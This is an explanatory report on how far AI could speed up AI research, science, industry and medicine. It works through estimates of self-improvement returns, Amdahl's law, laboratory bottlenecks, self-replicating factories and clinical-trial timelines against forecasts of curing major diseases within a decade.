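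Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When he drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them, though he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His more useful finding is that the outcome depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows, which is badly measured. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

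The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. It also assumes that AI never takes over the last human tasks, and it treats superhuman research judgement as only a gain in efficiency. These two assumptions may make an explosion look less likely.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to improve AI research for progress to sustain itself without more staff or computing power. They measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. One point is roughly the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, and they use data from past models to relate efficiency to the index. Under these assumptions, progress becomes self-sustaining if each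 extra point makes AI research about 15% more productive.

They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Models improved by 16 points between the release of Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, the total gain would have to be about ninefold.

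That puts the loop below the threshold on average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return on those points would have been 19%, well above the threshold. They think the returns have been rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

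Their result and Tadepalli's both place the loop close to the threshold, but they aren't independent, since both use similar figures for growth in efficiency and staff. They differ about what acceleration would mean. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while progress in messier fields stays slow, and it might be a "growth spurt" that ends once AI has made the easiest improvements to the process.

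Genewein and colleagues raise the related problem that if each new ability takes exponentially more effective computing power than the last, exponential growth in efficiency would bring new abilities only at a steady rate. Estimates of r don't settle this, because they measure how quickly software becomes more efficient, not what new abilities it gains.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

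Anthropic's figures show the sharpest change. Chan and colleagues report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Even if that 26% of the work took no time, research would finish only 1.35 times as fast unless the rest also sped up.

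OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which may produce much more or much less than a person does in a day. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

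People still direct much of the work. Among tasks of four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, more than half required someone to intervene at least once, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. But AI may soon take over research judgement too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared its models' choices about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

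The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks at the company, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

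The finding is important but less certain than that interval suggests. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but inventions made by people explain some of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

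In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require its staff to become roughly 40 times as productive, about ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued in response that people working about five times as fast would be enough. If METR is right that AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace by October, either staff productivity had risen enormously in six months or Anthropic's 40-fold estimate was much too high. The second explanation seems more likely, and it would mean that AI speeds up research more easily than the company believed.

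Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings mean Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", meaning progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period, although Globaia reports that the speed-up so far comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

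A doubling of pace doesn't show whether the acceleration will compound, because a loop with r below 1 can also begin with a large boost as AI takes over more of the work. To tell, researchers would have to know whether progress keeps speeding up when staff and computing power stop growing. AI companies have been adding both rapidly, and they publish almost nothing about how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running automated researchers.

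## How far experiments, equipment and factories hold back faster thinking

Automated AI research would supply far more thinking, but most sciences also need physical steps, such as growing cells, building a detector or leaving an alloy in salt water until it corrodes. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly, a project would still take as long as those steps.

### The part that stays slow

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the basic argument in 1967 about programs that run on several processors at once. Amdahl's law gives the overall gain from speeding up part of a job:

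speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ k)

Here f is the share of the original time that can't be shortened, and k is the factor by which the rest speeds up. Suppose a ten-year project includes one year of waiting for experiments. Even if the other nine years shrink to nothing, the project still takes a year, so the speedup can't exceed tenfold. For a hundredfold speedup, everything that happens outside a computer would have to take less than 1% of the ten years, or about five weeks.

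| Fixed share of project time | Speed-up if the rest goes 100 times as fast | Highest possible speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 1,000 |

Scientists' working hours roughly indicate how much of research faster thinking can't speed up. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models and questioned 528 scientists. Researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). If physical work got no faster, Amdahl's law would limit the gain from automating everything else to 2.5-fold.

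In Anthropic's own economic model, the gain in laboratory sciences is three- to fourfold, compared with 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and mathematics. The model holds research budgets constant, so the fourfold figure may come from using money saved on thinking to hire more laboratory workers. They would run more experiments, but not faster ones. At most, laboratory sciences would get about 40 years of progress in a decade unless the physical work also sped up.

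Those gains require AI that can do every non-physical task. In the same model, AI as it was in late 2026 would only double output in statistics and raise it by 41% in chemistry, even if every researcher used it.

Working hours can also understate the delay from physical work. A biologist might spend an hour setting up a culture, then write and plan during the week it takes to grow. Only the hour counts as physical work, but the culture would still take a week if AI did the writing and planning. In some fields, the share of a project's calendar time that faster thinking can't shorten is probably well above 40%.

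### Many experiments at once, few in a row

If an experiment takes a year, a well-funded laboratory can run a thousand versions of it at once. But when each round of experiments depends on the results of the last, only ten rounds fit into ten years. Building ten times as many laboratories would allow more experiments in each round without increasing the number of rounds.

How much experiments slow progress depends on how many must be done one after another. Finding the best of a thousand known catalysts takes one round of tests, because no test depends on the result of another. Working out how an unfamiliar disease develops may take many rounds, because each result changes what researchers need to ask next.

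A laboratory can save time by running experiments at once instead of one after another, but the number required grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose a problem takes ten one-year experiments in a row, and each result could point to any of ten next experiments. To finish in one year, the laboratory would have to run every experiment that might be needed, about 1.1 billion in all, of which ten would matter. If better theory narrowed each result to two plausible outcomes, 1,023 would be enough. Good predictions can therefore save time as well as money. They can't remove the wait when an experiment uses something that an earlier one has to produce, such as a new strain of mouse.

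Physical delays add to whatever limits remain on thinking. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models how much human judgement AI-assisted work still requires. It treats the result as a lower bound on total human effort, because laboratory work, shipping and regulatory approval add to it.

### Weak links

Economists approach the same problem by asking how easily plenty of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) model an economy in which every task is essential, so growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The usual example of such a weak link is the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break apart in 1986, although nearly everything else on board worked.

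The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is 1, enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. When it is below 1, there is a limit that no amount of thinking can exceed. Suppose thinking accounts for 70% of research spending, and equipment and physical work for the other 30%. If thinking becomes unlimited while the physical inputs don't grow, research effort can rise at most by this factor:

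maximum gain = (1 ÷ 0.3)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| σ | Maximum gain in research effort |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold |
| 0.8 | 120-fold |
| 0.9 | 51,000-fold |
| 1 | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same 70% and 30% in their allowance for laboratories, but they assume a σ of 1, the most favourable value in the table. They think a century of progress in a decade requires a roughly 1,000-fold rise in research effort. Without new equipment, that rise is possible only if σ is above about 0.85.

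The available evidence suggests a lower σ. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for labour and capital, which would cap the gain in research effort at 2.2- to 3.3-fold. But that estimate describes ordinary production, not AI researchers and laboratory equipment, and σ could be higher when people have time to change their methods. For example, a laboratory that runs short of microscopes this month has to queue for them, but with more time a million AI engineers might design one that costs a tenth as much.

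Computing is the best historical example of a weak-link economy. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's point that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. AI may be different, since it could take over deciding what to calculate.

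Even nearly complete automation need not make growth accelerate. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, if firms automate a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, the economy approaches full automation while growing at a steady rate. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, their formula implies that automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year sustains 2% annual growth, while 20% growth would require automating 10% of them each year.

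Jones and Tonetti fit a related model to American data and let automation speed up research, which then speeds up automation. If automation follows its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is a preliminary draft, and it relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

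Both simulations extend past rates of automation, so they don't test what would happen if AI learned nearly all cognitive work within a few years. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises them for this and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. The two sides could agree on the formula and still make very different forecasts, because they disagree about how soon the slow tasks will become fast.

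### Mathematics and the laboratory

Mathematics shows what AI can do when nobody has to wait for an experiment. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The recent pace is more than 60 times the earlier average.

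By this measure, mathematics briefly had an acceleration factor close to that needed to fit a millennium of progress into a decade. That pace could not last long on the same list, since the remaining 68 problems would run out in just over a year. A count of solved problems also leaves out the new theories and questions that mathematicians value at least as much.

Rounds of trial and error in mathematics are very short. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems and in October 2026 published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. Almost 3,000 rounds of that length fit into a year. But the model had no result to publish for nine problems in ten, so thinking still has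 limits even where no laboratory is needed.

OpenAI used parallel work on a much larger scale to get its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on it, and Live Science reported in September 2026 that they took 88 hours. A single agent would have to run for about a hundred years to match that total.

None of this has changed technology yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, though he is confident that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

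In laboratory science, early evidence suggests that untested hypotheses are building up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Saving that much time in a 45-hour week makes room for about 18% more work. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and to checking results.

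A backlog grows when people come up with ideas faster than laboratories can test them, as one would expect from Amdahl's law. But the survey relies on scientists' own impressions and doesn't measure whether discoveries are arriving faster. A longer list of ideas also isn't a loss if it lets scientists pick better ones. In an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu said more directly that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet do well.

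*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT, found that 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages were for reading and writing. Doing these faster can't speed up a project much if most of its time goes on experiments.

Mathematics needs no experiments, and computers can check its proofs, so comparing it with laboratory science doesn't show how much experiments alone slow research down. A theory of consciousness or of economic growth may need no laboratory either, but no program can certify that it is right. AI will probably advance such fields more slowly than mathematics, for reasons unrelated to equipment.

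### Getting more out of each experiment

Clever design can reduce both the number of experiments and the number of rounds. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 samples contains a contaminant, and a test takes a week. Testing the samples one after another could take almost twenty years. Testing half of them together, then half of whichever group contains the contaminated sample, and so on, takes ten weeks.

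An even better method is to number the samples in binary, with ten digits each, and make one pool per digit from the samples that have a 1 in that place. The laboratory can test all ten pools at the same time, and the results give the number of the bad sample after one week.

But the method depends on knowing all the possible answers in advance. Research often produces results nobody anticipated, and the next experiment has to wait for them. Greater intelligence also can't reduce the number of tests below a minimum. Nine yes-or-no tests can distinguish only 512 cases, too few to reliably find the sample. Measurements that provide more information help more here than greater intelligence, since reading a stretch of DNA provides as much information as thousands of yes-or-no tests.

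MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AIs could reanalyse old data. Biologists linked CRISPR to immunity this way, but old data will often lack a measurement that a new idea requires.

Simulation could replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse list materials science, robotics, biochemistry and the social sciences among the fields where it could help. It works best where scientists know the governing equations, as in much of engineering, or have plenty of measurements for training a model. Nobody has equations for a whole living cell, so simulating one would require data from a great many experiments. A good simulation can also add to the backlog of lab work, because if a model identifies a thousand promising materials, someone still has to make them.

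They also note that Einstein relied on thought experiments as much as physical ones to reach general relativity, rather than simply piling up data. This is a good example of how far thinking can go by itself, but after Einstein finished the theory in 1915, astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to test its prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight.

### Robots at the bench

Automated laboratories have so far done more to increase how many experiments can run at once than how many can run one after another. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports that a robot scientist called Adam could start up to 1,000 biology experiments a day, and that an automated line could make up to 6,048 films a day for electronic devices. Adam's experiments measured how yeast grew, and each could last up to five days. At five days each, at most 73 successive rounds fit into a year, however many experiments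 the robot starts.

Faster production doesn't guarantee faster discovery, either. In 2023, the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Working out what the robots had made took longer, and other chemists who re-examined the measurements argued that none of the 41 was a new material.

Few scientists have such equipment. *Beyond the Desk* (2026) says that robot arms for jobs like measuring out liquids are expensive and inflexible, and that most academic laboratories still do this work by hand.

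Robots would not have to be very fast to make a large difference. If physical work takes 40% of a scientist's time and AI does everything else instantly, robots that did the physical work four times as fast would make the scientist's work ten times as fast overall. A machine that runs day and night works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour week, so it could achieve this without moving faster than a person. A hundredfold gain is much harder, because the physical work would have to go 40 times as fast. Neither calculation includes the time cells take to grow.

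### Factories that build factories

Robots could also end the shortage of laboratories and equipment. At present, doubling a factory's machines without adding staff doesn't double its output. If robots could do almost all manual work, they could mine materials, assemble more robots and build more factories, and production would no longer depend on the number of human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this growth an industrial explosion. This expansion would also produce more chips and power for AI, so growth might keep accelerating.

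One estimate of how fast automated factories could multiply starts from construction times. Power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, although Tesla's factory in Shanghai took ten months. If an automated factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and three quarters of the factories did this while the rest made other goods, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years.

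An estimate based on costs gives much faster growth. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works almost without a break could replace five people who each earn $50,000 a year. After running costs, it would pay for itself in under six months, so an owner who reinvested everything could double the number of robots about twice a year. This assumes the robot is as skilled as a person, but MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general-purpose robots of 2025 to "an extremely drunk person". The wages it replaces would also fall as robots multiplied, reducing the return.

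Cheaper robots would offset part of that fall. The price of solar panels has dropped by about 20% with each doubling of the total installed. If humanoid robots followed the same pattern, each would cost about $2,500 by the time factories were making a billion a year.

Living things show that physics allows much faster self-copying than industry achieves. In ideal conditions, a population of fruit flies can double its total mass in under a week, and duckweed can do so in under two days. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't predict that industry will match these rates. Unlike fruit flies, industry needs computer chips and planning permission to grow.

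The doubling time greatly affects research. The table below combines the weak-link formula (σ = 0.5) with MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. It assumes unlimited thinking, so only laboratories, equipment and physical work hold research back.

| Growth of physical inputs to research | Years of progress in a decade |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18 |
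| Doubling every 2.5 years | 40 |
| Doubling every year | 110 |
| Doubling every 6 months | 260 |

With bottlenecks this severe, fitting a century of progress into a decade would require the supply of laboratories to double about every 13 months. Factories that copy themselves every two years would be too slow. If σ is closer to 1, much slower growth would be enough.

Any part of the process that still needs people could stop the explosion. Suppose people have to contribute 1% of the work that goes into each robot. If every worker in the industry moved to that 1%, output could rise at most a hundredfold. Reaching that limit would take more than 16 years if output doubled every two and a half years, and just over three if it doubled every six months. This is a milder version of Hossenfelder's objection that every component would have to scale up at once. The most advanced chips already depend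 on printing machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes.

Raw materials seem less likely to be what limits progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that generating a hundred times today's energy with solar panels would take about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the known and estimated resources. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more than that, though mostly in rock too poor to be worth mining today, and engineers might find substitutes. Governments could slow construction by requiring permits, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a single country that waived them would soon have most of the world's industry. That is plausible only if the country could make or buy every component it needed, so countries that control scarce components would have some power to slow it down.

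An industrial explosion would do much less to reduce latency. A particle accelerator that now takes ten years to build might take one year, and physicists could have twenty of them. But mice live for two to three years, so a laboratory testing whether a drug extends their lives has to wait about that long, however many mice it has.

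## How fast medicine could move, from drug design to longer lives

Human trials take longer than any other step in bringing a new medicine to patients. AI can already shorten the search for a drug, but a company still has to give the drug to people and find out what happens to them, sometimes years later. How much sooner cures could arrive depends mostly on how much of that waiting is necessary.

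### One drug, from target to patient

A new drug usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to play a part in a disease. Researchers look for a compound that changes what the target does, then test it in cells and animals. In phase 1, the first human trial, a few dozen people take the drug so that doctors can check for harm and choose a dose. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and a regulator then reviews the results.

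OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) estimates that developing a drug takes 12 to 15 years. Clinical trials average almost 7.5 years, and they became about seven months longer between 2008–2013 and 2014–2018. Review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes about ten months, down from more than two years in 1992. Together, trials and review leave around five years for everything before the first human dose.

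Only 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach approval, according to figures the industry group BIO compiled for 2011 to 2020. Of every 100 drugs, 52 get through phase 1, 15 through phase 2 and 9 through phase 3, and regulators approve 8. Phase 2 eliminates the largest share because it is often the first real test of whether a drug's target matters in people. An approved drug now costs about $2.6 billion to develop, including spending on failures, compared with about $5 million in the 1960s.

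The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Better tools have not reversed this decline so far, even though DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold over the same period and one method of making candidate compounds improved 800-fold. Stricter safety rules and the need to beat good existing drugs explain some of the rise in cost. Still, the decline is a reason not to assume that a huge gain at one step will carry through to patients.

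### The timetable with AI

The table below starts from these averages and changes one step at a time. The six-month figure for everything before human trials is deliberately optimistic, because it has to cover animal safety tests and manufacturing as well as design.

| Change, each added to the last | Before human trials | Trials | Review | Total | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
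| None | 5 years | 7.5 years | 0.8 years | 13.3 years | 8 |
| Design and animal tests in six months | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 8 |
| Success rate doubles | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 16 |
| Trials 20% shorter | 0.5 | 6 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 16 |
| Trials take one year | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 16 |

Trial length affects the date most. Cutting trials to one year saves 6.5 years, while cutting everything before them to six months saves 4.5. The 20% reduction is close to the forecast, in one analysis OpenAI cites, for AI tools that find eligible patients and improve trial design. The one-year figure comes from Amodei, who speculated in an interview that trials would take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo quotes the interview in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

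Doubling the success rate doubles the number of new drugs from the same trials, although it doesn't bring a successful drug to patients any sooner. This matters because companies already have more candidates than they can test. According to Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, when Ben Liu, head of the drug developer Formation Bio, pitched a promising academic drug to a pharmaceutical company, the company told him it had "more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute". For a company in that position, cheaper trials and fewer failures are worth more than extra designs.

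Testing many drugs at once can partly make up for a low success rate. With ten candidates for a disease and an 8% success rate, the chance that at least one works is 57%, and at 16% it is 83%. This assumes the candidates fail for unrelated reasons. Many Alzheimer's drugs relied on the same theory about the protein amyloid, so they tended to fail together, and the next attempt had to wait for a better theory. In the first row of the table, a decade is too short for even one full round of learning from such failures. It allows only one round in the next three rows and four in the last.

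Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan's forecast for the industry falls between these rows. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases* reports that he thinks AI could cut development from twelve years to seven or eight and raise the success rate from 8% to 16%. Trials and review alone now average more than eight years, so his timetable also requires faster trials.

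### What AI has achieved at the design stage

Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* observes that most machine learning in biology focuses on the work before human trials, where the evidence is best. One common task is designing a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design binders through reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

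Anthropic had reported similar work in August in *Claude accelerates protein design*. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the company's models produced binders for 14 of 15 targets, and two outside laboratories tested them. TechFeed reports that 23% to 27% of designs bound when a model worked on all the targets in one 48-hour session, and 35% when Anthropic's best model worked on them one at a time. The usual rate is 10% to 15%. The two companies used different targets, so their percentages don't show whose models are better.

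A higher hit rate reduces the number of tests needed but hardly shortens the wait for results. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 30 gives a 97% chance of at least one success. At 35%, testing eight gives the same chance. Because a laboratory can test 30 proteins at once, running 22 fewer tests saves little time. The larger saving is in the time of experts, who used to spend weeks or months designing binders for one target. A protein that binds its target may still have no effect on the disease.

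New methods could matter more than new molecules. Mion (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that in September 2026 Claude found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes. Amodei expects AI to make such discoveries far more often. But scientists demonstrated CRISPR as an editing tool in 2012, and the FDA approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. At the same pace, a method from 2026 would reach patients in 2037.

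### From the laboratory to the clinic

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations and the company's own programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. The details in 龙, in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, suggest that AI is now useful well beyond molecular design:

- **Food allergy.** Divergence Labs wants to strip an antibody called IgE from immune cells. Claude produced about 35,000 designs in a month, almost without help, and early tests found three that did this better than the standard drug.
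- **Cancer.** Generate Biomedicines used Claude to redesign part of the genetic instructions for CAR-T cells. One version was about 70% shorter, and cells with it made around ten times as many of the receptors they use to find tumours.
- **Paperwork.** At Enveda, Claude cut the human time needed to check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents from more than 25 hours to under three. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed.

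The muscular dystrophy work came from Mithril Medicine, a company that Anthropic bought. Its only employee, Cody Tranbarger, used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories and took one treatment from an idea to mouse experiments in less than 18 months, with encouraging early results. Human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest, so even with Claude's help, it will be about two more years before anyone can take the treatment.

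Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further in development than most drugs for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to pick the target and had a candidate for animal testing 18 months later. The drug entered phase 1 in under 30 months. In the phase 2a trial, which Xu, Ren and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

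The result is encouraging but far from proof. The trial mainly tested safety, and the margins of error for the two groups overlap (11 to 186 millilitres gained on the drug, and from 116 lost to 76 gained on placebo). Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Phase 1 began in early 2022, and after more than three years of human testing the drug has reached only a small phase 2 trial.

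The best count of success rates comes from a 2024 review by Jayatunga and colleagues of AI-discovered drugs in trials. Of the 24 drugs that had finished phase 1, 21 succeeded (88%), compared with the usual 52%. In phase 2, four out of ten succeeded (40%), compared with the usual 29%. If both rates held and the phase 3 success rate stayed the same, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs would reach approval, more than double the present rate.

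That would match Narasimhan's hopes, but the phase 2 figure is based on ten drugs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Success in phase 1 is weak evidence that a drug works, since a drug that does nothing can still be safe. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, reasonably said in Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025) that it was "too early to call it", because the first wave of AI-designed drugs was only then entering early trials.

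As of early December 2026, regulators seem not to have approved any drug that AI designed from scratch. OpenAI found that none had got through phase 3 by mid-2025. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, succeeded in phase 3 later that year, but its inventors relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to count it as AI-designed. AI has had more success in finding new uses for old drugs. In February 2020, BenevolentAI used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Doctors already knew the drug's side effects, which helped the FDA authorise that use nine months later.

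### "Relics of the past"

In November 2026, Amodei told prospective investors in Anthropic's stock market flotation that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes the remark from a promotional video. He had a financial reason to be optimistic, but he had published much the same timetable two years earlier, when Anthropic was not selling shares to the public.

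*Machines of Loving Grace* makes a more careful forecast than the video. It predicts that some rare cancers will persist, says that existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse, and lists heart disease under "improved treatment". Its timeline of five to ten years also starts only when powerful AI arrives, whereas the video's decade starts now.

Many people in medicine objected. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the outcome would be amazing but unlikely, because much of biology is still unknown and "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", the part that takes longest (Marcus, 2026, *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*). He expects steady, incremental progress. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who is very optimistic about AI in health, called the ten-year goal impossible, as did Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, according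 to Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?* The head of a cancer-drug company thought it more realistic that advanced cancer would become a chronic illness that people live with, as HIV has.

According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* argued that curing these diseases within a decade is impossible because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, which no algorithm can skip. The magazine also pointed out that Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, raised $5 billion in November but hasn't yet begun a human trial.

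Seven years fit into ten, so the arithmetic doesn't rule out the forecast, but it leaves very little room. With trials and review at their average length, a drug would have to enter phase 1 by about the summer of 2028 to gain approval before November 2036. Anthropic's own muscular dystrophy treatment would miss that date. The drugs that ended all four groups of diseases would therefore have to be in trials already, or within two years, and work the first time. Nobody has candidates like that for Alzheimer's, let alone for every mental illness. The critics are right unless trials become much shorter.

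Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, described slower change in the same article, saying AI is "creeping into everything we are doing every day". Pfizer's uses include drafting documents and summarising safety reports from 140 countries, and the company hopes to get twice as many promising drugs through late-stage trials. A large company is likely to notice gradual gains first because it fits AI into existing work, so his account is better evidence about 2026 than about what more capable AI could do by 2036.

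### Very effective drugs need smaller trials

Amodei's best answer to the critics is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He notes that the average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. Doctors need many patients to distinguish a benefit that small from luck, but they would need far fewer for a drug with a very large effect.

Statistics support him. Suppose half the patients in a trial take the drug and half take a placebo, and doctors count how many have a heart attack, a fracture or some other event. For a 90% chance of detecting a real effect by the usual standard, the number of events the trial needs is roughly:

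events needed = 42 ÷ (ln h)²

Here h is the event rate among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated patients. The table applies the formula to an event that happens to 2% of untreated patients a year.

| Share of events the drug prevents | Events needed | Patient-years of observation | Time with 10,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 840 | 47,000 | 4.7 years |
| 50% | 90 | 5,900 | 7 months |
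| 90% | 8 | 730 | 4 weeks |

Going from a mediocre drug to an excellent one reduces the observation needed by a factor of more than 60, a far larger gain than any improvement in paperwork could bring.

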